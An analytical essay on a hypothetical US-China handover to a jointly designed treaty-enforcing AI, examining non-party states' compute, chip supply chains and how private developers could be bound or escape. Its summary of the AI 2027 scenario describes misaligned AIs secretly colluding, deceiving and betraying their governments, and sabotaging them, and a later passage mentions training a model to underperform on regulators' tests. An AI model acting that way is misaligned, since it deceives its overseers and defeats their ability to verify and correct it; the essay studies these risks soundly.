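# Non-party states and private developers during a bilateral AI handover

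## What would a bilateral AI handover be, and who would stand outside it?

A bilateral AI handover is a hypothetical arrangement in which two rival powers, in practice the United States and China, would replace their separate national AI systems with one they had designed together, the joint successor. They would make the change in a staged handover, timed so that neither side was ever defenceless against the other. Nobody has negotiated such a deal. The idea appears in writing about how an AI arms race might end without war, and the one detailed description is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story with two alternative endings.

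Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over data until the model's internal numbers, called its weights, settle at useful values. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised AI chips in data centres. *AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time.

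Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms rather than compute, and algorithms can spread as ideas. A developer can also use distillation, training a new model on a stronger one's outputs, to gain some of its ability without paying for the research behind it. Both make it harder for two governments to keep advanced AI to themselves.

### Why two rivals might want a joint successor

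Two rivals have more obvious choices than building an AI together. They can race, one can try to win outright, or they can agree to stop. Each has a drawback that a joint successor is supposed to avoid.

Racing leaves both sides little time to check what they are building. In the story, China's leaders suspect that their best model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers never intended. Slowing down would put them further behind, so they choose a quick fix that everyone present finds plausible and continue.

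Winning outright appeals to whoever is ahead, and the fictional American president chooses it over a deal. But a government that expects a rival's AI to overthrow it within a year or two has a reason to fight now, and in the story China considers war and makes vague nuclear threats.

A pause is the easiest deal to verify, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off. But both countries give up most of what AI could do for them, and each would assume the other had kept a few hidden clusters. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a cluster with 5 percent of the earlier compute can do research at roughly 5 percent of the earlier speed. Secret research at that pace is tolerable for a while, but over the years it favours whichever country is better at smuggling and spying.

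The strongest alternative to the joint successor is a milder kind of cap, in which each country would register its advanced chips with the other and fit them with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are computing. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could work if each side let the other help design the devices and watch their installation, with regular inspections afterwards. Small secret data centres would then matter less, because AI research needs a lot of compute and the large monitored centres would outpace them. A monitored cap would therefore achieve much of what the joint successor would, with less exotic technology.

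A joint successor would add protection against cheating. A monitoring device can report a breach, but governments must then decide how to respond while each still owns a national AI that can go straight back to racing. After a completed handover, neither side has such a system to return to, and the AI running in the cheating country's own data centres would resist the breach. Both countries would also keep the benefits of very capable AI, which they would lose under a pause.

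A bilateral handover would require somebody to build an AI that reliably upholds a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is impossible today. They expect it to become easy once researchers know how to align superintelligent systems, since an AI that can be made to follow its developer's written specification could also be made to follow a treaty. That inference seems too quick. A company that writes a specification for its own model can test the model however it likes and has no reason to suspect itself. Two rival states would each worry that the other had planted a hidden loyalty in the shared system, and each would need evidence strong enough to overcome that suspicion.

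### Consensus-1

The joint successor in *AI 2027* is called Consensus-1. The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect of working against them. Consensus-1 appears in both endings, the one where the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 and the one where it votes to slow down.

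The slowdown ending describes the mechanism more fully. In July 2028 the two countries' superintelligent systems do the actual bargaining and then report to their governments. They agree to design a new AI together whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, ahead of any later order and any attempt to retrain it. They also design tamper-evident chips that can run only that AI. Chip factories switch to making these chips, and each country refits its data centres in increments so that both finish at around the same time. International monitors check the work, which takes several months. On this account, the two sides need to find only a supermajority of the existing chips, and whether the arrangement would last depends heavily on that claim.

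Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this removes any need for trust. They give the example of one side defecting when the replacement is 30 percent complete. That side would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that runs the new AI and all of its adversary's infrastructure at the same time. It could still hide some data centres, but most of its own national infrastructure would be required to track them down.

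Suppose each side starts with 100 units of compute, a crude stand-in for power. If one side defects when 10 percent of the chips have been replaced, it commands 90 units against 110. At 30 percent it has 70 against 130, and at 50 percent it has 50 against 150. Defection is most tempting at the start and becomes a worse bet with each batch replaced. This fits a detail in the story, where the two countries can replace their most important chips first so that defection becomes a bad bet early on.

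The calculation changes when the two sides are unequal, as they are in the story. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has about five times as much compute as DeepCent. If the Americans have 500 units and the Chinese 100, then with 30 percent of chips replaced, an American defector would command 350 units against 250, made up of the 150 it had already converted and all 100 of China's. It would keep the advantage until it had converted 40 percent of its own chips, however many the Chinese had converted by then. China would be no worse off than with no deal, but it would not be safe. Converting at the same pace therefore does not protect both sides equally, and a handover between unequal powers would probably need the stronger one to go first. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not work through this case.

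In the race ending, the two countries have filled up with new weapons by 2029, and their AIs propose Consensus-1 as the way out. Its official goal is for both nations, and everyone else, to flourish. Monitors watch the Americans replace their old chips, and China follows a similar procedure. But the systems that designed Consensus-1 were misaligned. They built it to serve their own aims, as a compromise that spared them from fighting each other, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

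The slowdown ending is happier for most people, but DeepCent's AI is misaligned there too and secretly betrays its government. The public treaty is a cover for a deal between the two AIs to divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to the American side. Consensus-1 enforces this deal, which the White House knows about but Beijing does not. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the Communist Party's attempts to put down protests, and the Party falls.

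In both endings, the monitoring of the chips works, but at least one government is still badly deceived about the AI that runs on them. Inspectors can count chips, but it may be impossible for any inspector to establish what a superintelligent system is loyal to. In the story, the people on the losing end depend on AIs to tell them.

All of this is a story, which can show at most that the idea is coherent, not that it is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their forecast becomes much less certain after 2026 and that they are not recommending the slowdown ending.

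### Who would stand outside

The arithmetic above includes only two players. It leaves out the outsiders, meaning anyone else with capable AI whom the agreement does not effectively bind. The agreement fails to bind them for different reasons, so a measure that works on one outsider may have no effect on another.

A treaty binds only its parties, the governments that accept it. If Washington and Beijing signed a handover treaty, other states could go on building data centres and training models. They would owe the two powers no inspections and would break no promise by overtaking them. Washington and Beijing could offer these states incentives or threaten them, but could not hold them to the treaty.

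Companies do not sign treaties, so a laboratory in California or Hangzhou would come under the handover only once its government had written the rules into law and enforced them. In *AI 2027* this goes smoothly. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. According to a footnote, this works because the heads of those companies cooperate, bring no lawsuits and accept token payments. By then China has already merged its best researchers into a collective under DeepCent. Real executives might go to court, or move people and chips to a non-party state, where neither government's law would reach them.

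Open-weight models are the oddest case because there may be nobody to negotiate with. Their developers have released the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run, alter or build on them. Even if a developer signs an agreement or goes out of business, the copies remain, some of them on machines inside the United States and China. The two powers could still try to control the chips that run these copies, but chips that can run only the joint successor are a safeguard only where someone has installed them.

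A company in a non-party state could also combine these routes by starting from published weights and improving them by distillation from the two powers' models, while those models were on sale.

How much outsiders matter depends largely on coverage, the share of the world's AI chips that the agreement monitors or controls, and on margin, the gap between the AI that the parties can actually use and the best that any outsider has. A handover with high coverage and a wide margin might survive a good deal of outside activity. If the margin is thin, an outsider could overtake the two powers while they slow down to replace their systems.

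*AI 2027* mostly assumes that no outsider can keep pace. Its United States holds about 70 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2027, and it puts China at about 12 percent in mid-2026, which would leave under a fifth for everyone else. Coverage is incomplete even within the United States, where about 20 of the 70 percentage points are in small clusters or critical applications, or are otherwise too hard to consolidate. Abroad, Russia resents its position and hints at "strategic countermeasures", and some European leaders call for an independent effort, which never has the capability to matter. In the slowdown ending, other countries join a world government around 2030, under United Nations branding and obvious American control. Neither ending includes an outsider that keeps pace, so the scenario doesn't show how a handover would fare against one. Measurement is needed to tell whether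 the real gaps between countries are as wide as the fictional ones.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI risks and warnings, but they are not discussing anything like a handover. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade consultations. Within days, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and on a channel for AI-related incidents.

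The White House calls the subject of the agreement "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and says both leaders agreed to use it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's bulletin on the agreement, uses "artificial intelligence" instead. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A shared AI with a duty to enforce a treaty against both governments would go well beyond what Kratsios was ruling out.

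Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the American preparation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, while continuing to compete. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

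Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one official's account of a principle, and neither side has explained how it would work in practice, as Udinmwen observed at the end of the month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. EconoTimes still listed it as pending on 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit ended, and a meeting between the two leaders is not a working session of the dialogue.

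## How far behind the United States and China are other states?

*AI 2027* gives all countries outside the United States and China less than a fifth of the world's AI compute between them, and the newest measurement is similar. On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI chips and models, published national shares based on customs records and estimates of China's own chip production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries.

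### Who has the chips

Many writers still use older figures. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by an Oxford-led group of academics and policy researchers, gave the United States about 75 percent of AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Its American and Chinese figures trace back to Epoch AI's tally of large chip clusters in May 2025.

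China's apparent fall from 15 to 10 percent is probably not a real decline, because the two counts measure different things. A tally of clusters includes only the facilities that researchers can find. Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025 the tally held 1,079,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity measured in Nvidia H100 chips) in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. Epoch has since estimated that smugglers alone brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, and that this would be around a third of China's total. China would then have had about two million, more than eight times the tally's figure. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats Chinese figures as lower bounds. A method that misses most of China's chips could also miss a government cluster in Russia or the Gulf.

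Estimates of compute share also depend on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the numerical background to a scenario about Europe's future, estimates that China has about 11.5 percent of current compute measured by the electricity its chips draw, but only about 5 percent measured in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. It puts Europe at about 5 percent.

| Estimate | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
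|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, known large clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, chips delivered since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Europe 2031, forecast by electricity use | for 2031 | just under 70% | about 15% | about 16% |

Other states control less than 18 percent of the world's AI compute, because foreign companies own or use some of the chips located there. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of their data centres are abroad. Customers can also rent chips on another continent, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Chinese firms do this in Southeast Asia, and Washington is tightening chip rules for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to stop them, according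 to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026).

AI capacity outside the United States and China can grow quickly even if its share of the world total stays steady. Europe 2031 expects world AI capacity to rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Europe would then have almost 21 gigawatts and the other countries outside the United States and China about 40, which together is about twice the world total at the start of 2026. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. If they are right, an agreement covering the 84 percent of capacity in the United States and China in 2031 would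 be much less reassuring than one with the same coverage today.

Much of that growth has only been announced. The United Arab Emirates plans 5 gigawatts, India about 5, South Korea 4 and Saudi Arabia 3.5, while Europe 2031's list of gigawatt-scale plans does not include Russia. The Emirati campus depends on a May 2025 agreement under which, according to Egan (2025) in *Global Compute and National Security*, the United States would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Cheap energy gives the Gulf only a limited advantage. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank model of 85 countries, Lokshin (2026) finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, because they all pay the same world price for hardware. Lokshin concludes that credible institutions matter more to exporters than cheap power. A government building a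 model for its own use would not need foreign customers' trust, but it would still need the chips.

### The models other countries have made

Other states hold a smaller share of the best models than of the chips. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to an August 2026 chart that Dror Poleg made from Epoch's database of notable models.

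Training compute is only a rough guide to how good a model is. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines ten benchmarks into one score. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a 2026 talk about the index, says the United States and China dominate the field, with notable contributions from France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Japan, India and Russia are not on that list, but they may still have useful models, and a public leaderboard would not include a model that a government kept for its armed forces.

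In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what it would take for middle-sized countries to catch up, Leicht (2026) writes that neither Mistral, the French company usually named as Europe's best hope, nor Canada's Cohere, which he pairs with Germany's Aleph Alpha, has come anywhere near the frontier. He proposes hiring their staff for a new project and dropping the companies' structures.

"Not near" is harder to express in months. Abecassis and colleagues describe national champions as behind the frontier but don't say by how much. They say the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by more than six months overall, though elsewhere in the memo they mention a three-month lag in certain capabilities. A government with enough chips can run those models whatever its own companies achieve, so as a user of AI it need be no further behind than the open-weight lag, which changes from month to month.

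A country is probably further behind as a developer. Leicht guesses that a very well-funded coalition could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch, if things went well and it could buy American chips. Money and chips may not be enough. Leicht notes that xAI, Elon Musk's company, now rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and that Meta is struggling despite its resources.

### The case for pooling

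Abecassis and colleagues use "bridge powers" for countries with real talent, data and computing infrastructure but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. They think these countries face a bad choice. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can restrict access, copy sensitive data or raise prices, but if they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces fall behind. According to Leicht, in June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, over a domestic cybersecurity concern, and allied countries lost access as a side effect.

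The proposed solution is a joint laboratory modelled on Airbus and the particle physics centre CERN. The economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can split one bill. Running costs grow with the number of users, so each country can pay its own. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive single training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest cluster will cost about $20.6 billion. They say almost no bridge power could sustain these costs alone, but a group could.

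They think much of the capacity is already on its way. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027 and has committed more than €20 billion. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and that an inspiring project might bring many of them home.

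The figure of 87 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from Google Scholar's list of people who tag themselves with "machine learning" and counts anyone born outside the two countries, even if they have spent their career in California. Birthplace is a poor guide to whether someone would move back.

The cost projections cover single training runs and single clusters, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a leading laboratory may undertake several such projects a year. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, who expects training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2026, while their own figure is about $1.15 billion. Leicht starts from what a whole laboratory spends, including failed experiments, further training after the main run and the AI agents that do much of the daily coding. His total is about $500 billion over four years: $275 billion to $300 billion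 for three million chips and secure data centres to house them, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion to compensate voters and regions that might otherwise turn against the project. He says the chip numbers could be well off but should be the right order of magnitude. The five gigafactories would supply about a sixth of the chips he thinks necessary.

Leicht's more serious objection is political. The chips come mainly from Nvidia, and Washington could block their sale to a project designed to match American capabilities. It could also offer one member a generous private deal to leave. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and he expects no government to try. Abecassis and colleagues partly concede the point about chips, writing in their notes that sufficient compute in practice means American-made processors and that the plan assumes continued access to them.

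Neither side was writing about a bilateral handover, and the prospect of one would change both calculations. A joint successor under American and Chinese control is close to the worst case that Leicht says would justify the expense, because outsiders could no longer play the two suppliers off against each other. It would also give Washington and Beijing a shared reason to withhold chips. Outsiders would want an independent frontier model more but find it harder to build, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

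### Leverage without models

Several states with no frontier model of their own can hinder those that have one. According to Epoch AI, advanced AI chips need three components that are in short supply: advanced logic wafers, the packaging that joins the pieces of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the wafers and packages the chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that AI companies consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck on building more compute.

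The memory in AI chips comes largely from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that without foreign memory, that figure could drop to around 1 percent by 2028.

TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Europe 2031 forecasts that the supply of those machines will be the main limit on world AI compute for the rest of the decade.

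Japan's position is more spread out. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and find Japanese firms in a broad range of layers but in only a few elements of each. Japan's best-known strengths are in materials. An unsigned web page, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, puts Japan's share at about 55 percent of silicon wafers and 70 percent of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in chip-making, though these figures are best treated as rough.

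In the *AI 2027* scenario, chip factories simply switch to producing tamper-evident chips for Consensus-1. Most of the real factories that could do this are in Taiwan, and they use Dutch machines and Korean memory. The two powers would therefore need to cooperate with states outside the handover or coerce them. Those states could ask for something in return, and could also sell to other outsiders.

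Other states' leverage has limits. Liu and Turobov warn that neither hosting a factory nor being home to the firm that owns it gives a government control. Cutting off supplies also takes time to have an effect. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines tomorrow, every AI chip already in a data centre would keep running. Leicht suggests that a middle-power coalition could threaten to withhold machines and memory if Washington cut off its chips, but he calls this a highly risky bet because it uses up the coalition's best source of leverage on one project. China has leverage too, as it possesses about 90 percent of the rare earths that semiconductor manufacturing requires, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*.

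### How a halt would change the gap

The present gap reflects a period in which the leaders are still advancing, and a handover would slow or stop them. The followers' current speed, however, depends partly on the leaders' work. Egan gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after its release. Many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by distillation or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. If the leaders stopped releasing models, followers would have nothing new to distil and fewer published methods to copy. Leicht adds that they would lose the use of new American coding agents, which already do much of the work in frontier laboratories. Followers would also stop receiving better chips if factories reserved them for the joint successor.

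Those considerations suggest that today's gap understates how far behind followers would be, but others suggest that it overstates the distance. The first is that followers would be chasing a fixed target. Egan estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that it falls threefold each year, which is nearly the same rate. Matching the leaders' last model would therefore take less compute every year, so followers would get closer to it even if they bought no more chips.

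Outsiders could also hire the people the leaders no longer needed. Leicht's estimate of $65 billion for staffing is so high partly because his project must outbid American laboratories and buy out the shares that recruits would forfeit. A government that shut those laboratories down would remove the competition. Former employees remember their laboratories' methods, and Leicht treats hiring them as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He also thinks this is becoming less effective as companies divide their research so that no one person can see all of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough that a government could track them. Displaced researchers would also have AI assistants, since anyone who had already downloaded a strong open-weight model could keep using it.

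A rough calculation shows how much depends on which of these effects dominates. Suppose an outsider has a tenth of the compute used to train the leaders' last model. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, it can match that model in about two years with the chips it already has. But much of that progress comes from the leaders' own research. If research slows in proportion to compute, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, the outsider would improve its algorithms only about 12 percent a year. The table adds different rates of chip growth. Europe 2031 puts current worldwide growth in AI compute at about 2.2 times a year and projects that it will slow to 1.25 times by 2031.

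| Years for an outsider to close a tenfold gap | No new chips | Chips grow 1.25 times a year | Chips grow 2.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving threefold a year | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Algorithms improve 12 percent a year | 21 | 7 | 2.6 |

In the model, if the leaders' research stopped spreading, an outsider that could not buy more chips would take about two decades to catch up, and one that could buy them freely would take under three years. If their research kept spreading, the supply of chips would matter much less. The model's inputs are guesses, and it leaves out data, talent and luck.

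Outsiders in the chip industry have already gained from a deal between two leading countries. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States that its firms would not sell memory chips below set prices anywhere in the world. According to *The Geography of Compute*, an essay on the industry's history, South Korea had not signed and could undercut those prices. Its share of the market for the main type of memory chip rose from 5 to 40 percent in the years that followed, while Japan's fell from 75 to 20. The agreement was surely not the only cause, and a price floor is a much weaker restraint than a halt on development. But the firms that gained most started with a share that might have looked too small to worry about.

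### MIRI's "couple of years"

The best-known estimate of how long developers outside the United States and China would need to catch up comes from the MIRI draft treaty. Scher and colleagues propose a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, led by the two powers, and insist that it cover every country. They say that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both powers stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, "likely in a couple of years".

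The only source Scher and colleagues give is a web page, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which they consulted in October 2025. It plots the benchmark scores of each country's leading models over time. Such a chart shows how long ago the leaders had the score that a third country has now. This measures past lag, and Scher and colleagues offer no calculation to turn it into a forecast of what would happen after a halt. The lag built up while American and Chinese developers were publishing freely and third countries could learn from their new models, which a halt would prevent. The leaders were also still advancing, and a halt would stop that too. The page now plots countries on a newer measure, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, so it no longer shows quite what Scher and colleagues saw.

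Two years is still plausible, because the table gives that figure for a tenfold gap if algorithms keep improving and chips do not. That is only the time needed to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, and an outsider that caught up would have no one ahead to copy the rest of the way.

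## What could private AI companies do while the two governments dismantle?

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap missiles, each government owned the missiles it had to destroy. Private contractors had built the American ones, but the president did not have to buy them back. AI systems, by contrast, mostly belong to companies. Five American firms own most of the world's AI compute, and developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic own the strongest models.

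Some of these developers also have public shareholders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its shareholders now have a stake in models that a staged handover would retire.

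American firms run some of their data centres abroad, and Chinese developers rent chips in Southeast Asia. A government that ordered its companies to dismantle would have to enforce the order on hardware in other countries.

### Binding companies at home

Licensing is the gentlest method. A government would forbid frontier training without a permit and attach conditions to it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has drafted several possible conditions in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a pause, in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. A looser version sets minimum shares, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so any company that used the 25 percent to improve its own models would be giving the results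 to competitors.

Another rule would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The most ambitious option would cap risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group thinks Washington could impose some kind of slowdown today with almost no preparation.

A company could obey such rules and still get ready to race. It could generate large amounts of training data before a pause and store it, or pay another firm to generate data and buy it back. It could also train a model to do badly on the regulators' tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors with enough access would probably notice.

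In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) go further and propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's laboratories, with read-only access to messages, code and records of what the chips have computed. Companies would object that this gives away trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that secrets already leak as staff change employers and publish papers, and that a determined state could steal most of the rest. That seems a fair answer for a slowdown. In a handover, though, inspectors would also have to establish that nobody had kept a copy of the old model, and work logs cannot prove that because the weights fit on a handful of hard drives.

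To get the models and chips themselves, a government would have to take or buy them. In the United States the obvious statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defence contracts ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include computing capacity. But Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and it is doubtful that the remaining powers would allow a president to close a laboratory and sell its chips to a competitor. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress.

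Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require fair payment. For Anthropic alone, that might be roughly its market value. The share price would fall as soon as investors heard about the handover, so the owners and the government would fight over which day's price to use. A ban would be cheaper, since governments rarely owe compensation for a safety rule, but a company would surely argue that banning its whole business amounts to confiscation.

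The US government can move fast with powers it already has. Leicht recounts that in June 2026 it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. But that order covered only that model, and Anthropic was still developing new ones in the autumn.

Beijing faces fewer obstacles to controlling its companies. They must register public generative AI services with the internet regulator, Communist Party committees sit inside large firms, and no court will overrule the Party. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start.

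This difference could cause trouble between the two governments. If an American developer sued, Chinese officials could follow the case in open court. American officials would have much less chance of learning that a Chinese company was resisting, or that someone in Beijing had quietly allowed it to.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a scenario in which each country merges its companies into a national project. In China, the companies start by sharing ideas, then share weights and divide tasks between data centres. At first they have only about half of China's AI compute between them. Researchers eventually move to secure housing beside a new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant, which also makes it hard for them to leave the country.

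In the story, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing companies' projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This consolidation is easier than a handover because it helps the US in the race and benefits the leading company. In a handover, the leading company would also have to give up its own best model, and we can't infer from the consolidation whether it would agree to that.

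A real American merger might also be slow. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but raises the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. If five companies split the American total equally, each would have less than twice China's pooled compute.

A single company that refused to convert its chips could endanger the whole arrangement. Chinese officials would see unconverted American chips and could not easily tell whether the owner was defying Washington or working for it.

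### Leaving the jurisdiction

People can move more easily than data centres. In a post defending its draft treaty, MIRI warns that if even a few leading researchers went to a non-party state, AI projects there would benefit disproportionately. Whole companies can also relocate. Manus, an AI-agent start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

MIRI's remedies include do-not-assist rules that would still bind people and firms that move abroad, and paid positions in safer research, which would force a non-party state to pay more to hire the same people. The jobs are probably the more dependable remedy, because arresting a researcher who has settled in a country that wants them there requires that country's help.

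A laboratory that relocated would still need access to chips, and the quickest way to get it is to rent time in a data centre abroad. Chip export controls may not cover such rentals because no hardware crosses a border.

The US government tried to close this gap to Chinese developers with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires an American licence for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

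Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If halving a company's compute doubles the interval, which is a crude assumption, at least half of Moonshot's usable compute would be abroad.

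American developers were blocking distillation at the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames both measures for delays to flagship models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, so the delays so far do not show what a chip rule achieves by itself. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is as pessimistic as its title suggests. But by Moonshot's own estimate, a company that had lost all its foreign chips would still release major models, perhaps one a year.

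In a handover, the United States could use the same kind of licence against any company that had left, and would have Beijing's support. Beijing would need a matching rule for Chinese-made chips. Neither rule would do much about chips that a non-party state already had and was willing to rent out.

Companies could also transfer weights, chips and staff to foreign subsidiaries before the handover began. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity under the law of the country that registers it, but Washington or Beijing could still pressure the parent company while it owned the subsidiary. A sale to local investors would remove that leverage, and the host government might encourage the sale or take over the subsidiary's data centre. A state with many chips but no frontier model could get one very quickly this way.

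The riskiest time is probably between the announcement of a handover and the first inspections. The two governments would need at least months to negotiate, and every company would know what was coming, so controls on moving weights abroad would have to be in force before the talks became public.

### What one company's delay achieves

Companies might also slow down without an order. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports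 in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that those six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, in which capability depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, and AI systems do a growing share of this work, so each advance speeds up the next.

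Lifland assumes that research continues while the training run waits, which probably explains most of the result. The company keeps using its existing models to find better methods, then applies them when the run starts. The new model arrives late but is better than it would have been in November.

Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low and describes the model's results for other policies as highly uncertain. The estimate counts only the time until certain abilities arrive, so it would miss the benefit if the extra weeks stopped somebody stealing the weights. It also depends on AI taking over much of AI research. If progress came mostly from large training runs, a six-week delay could set the company back nearly six weeks.

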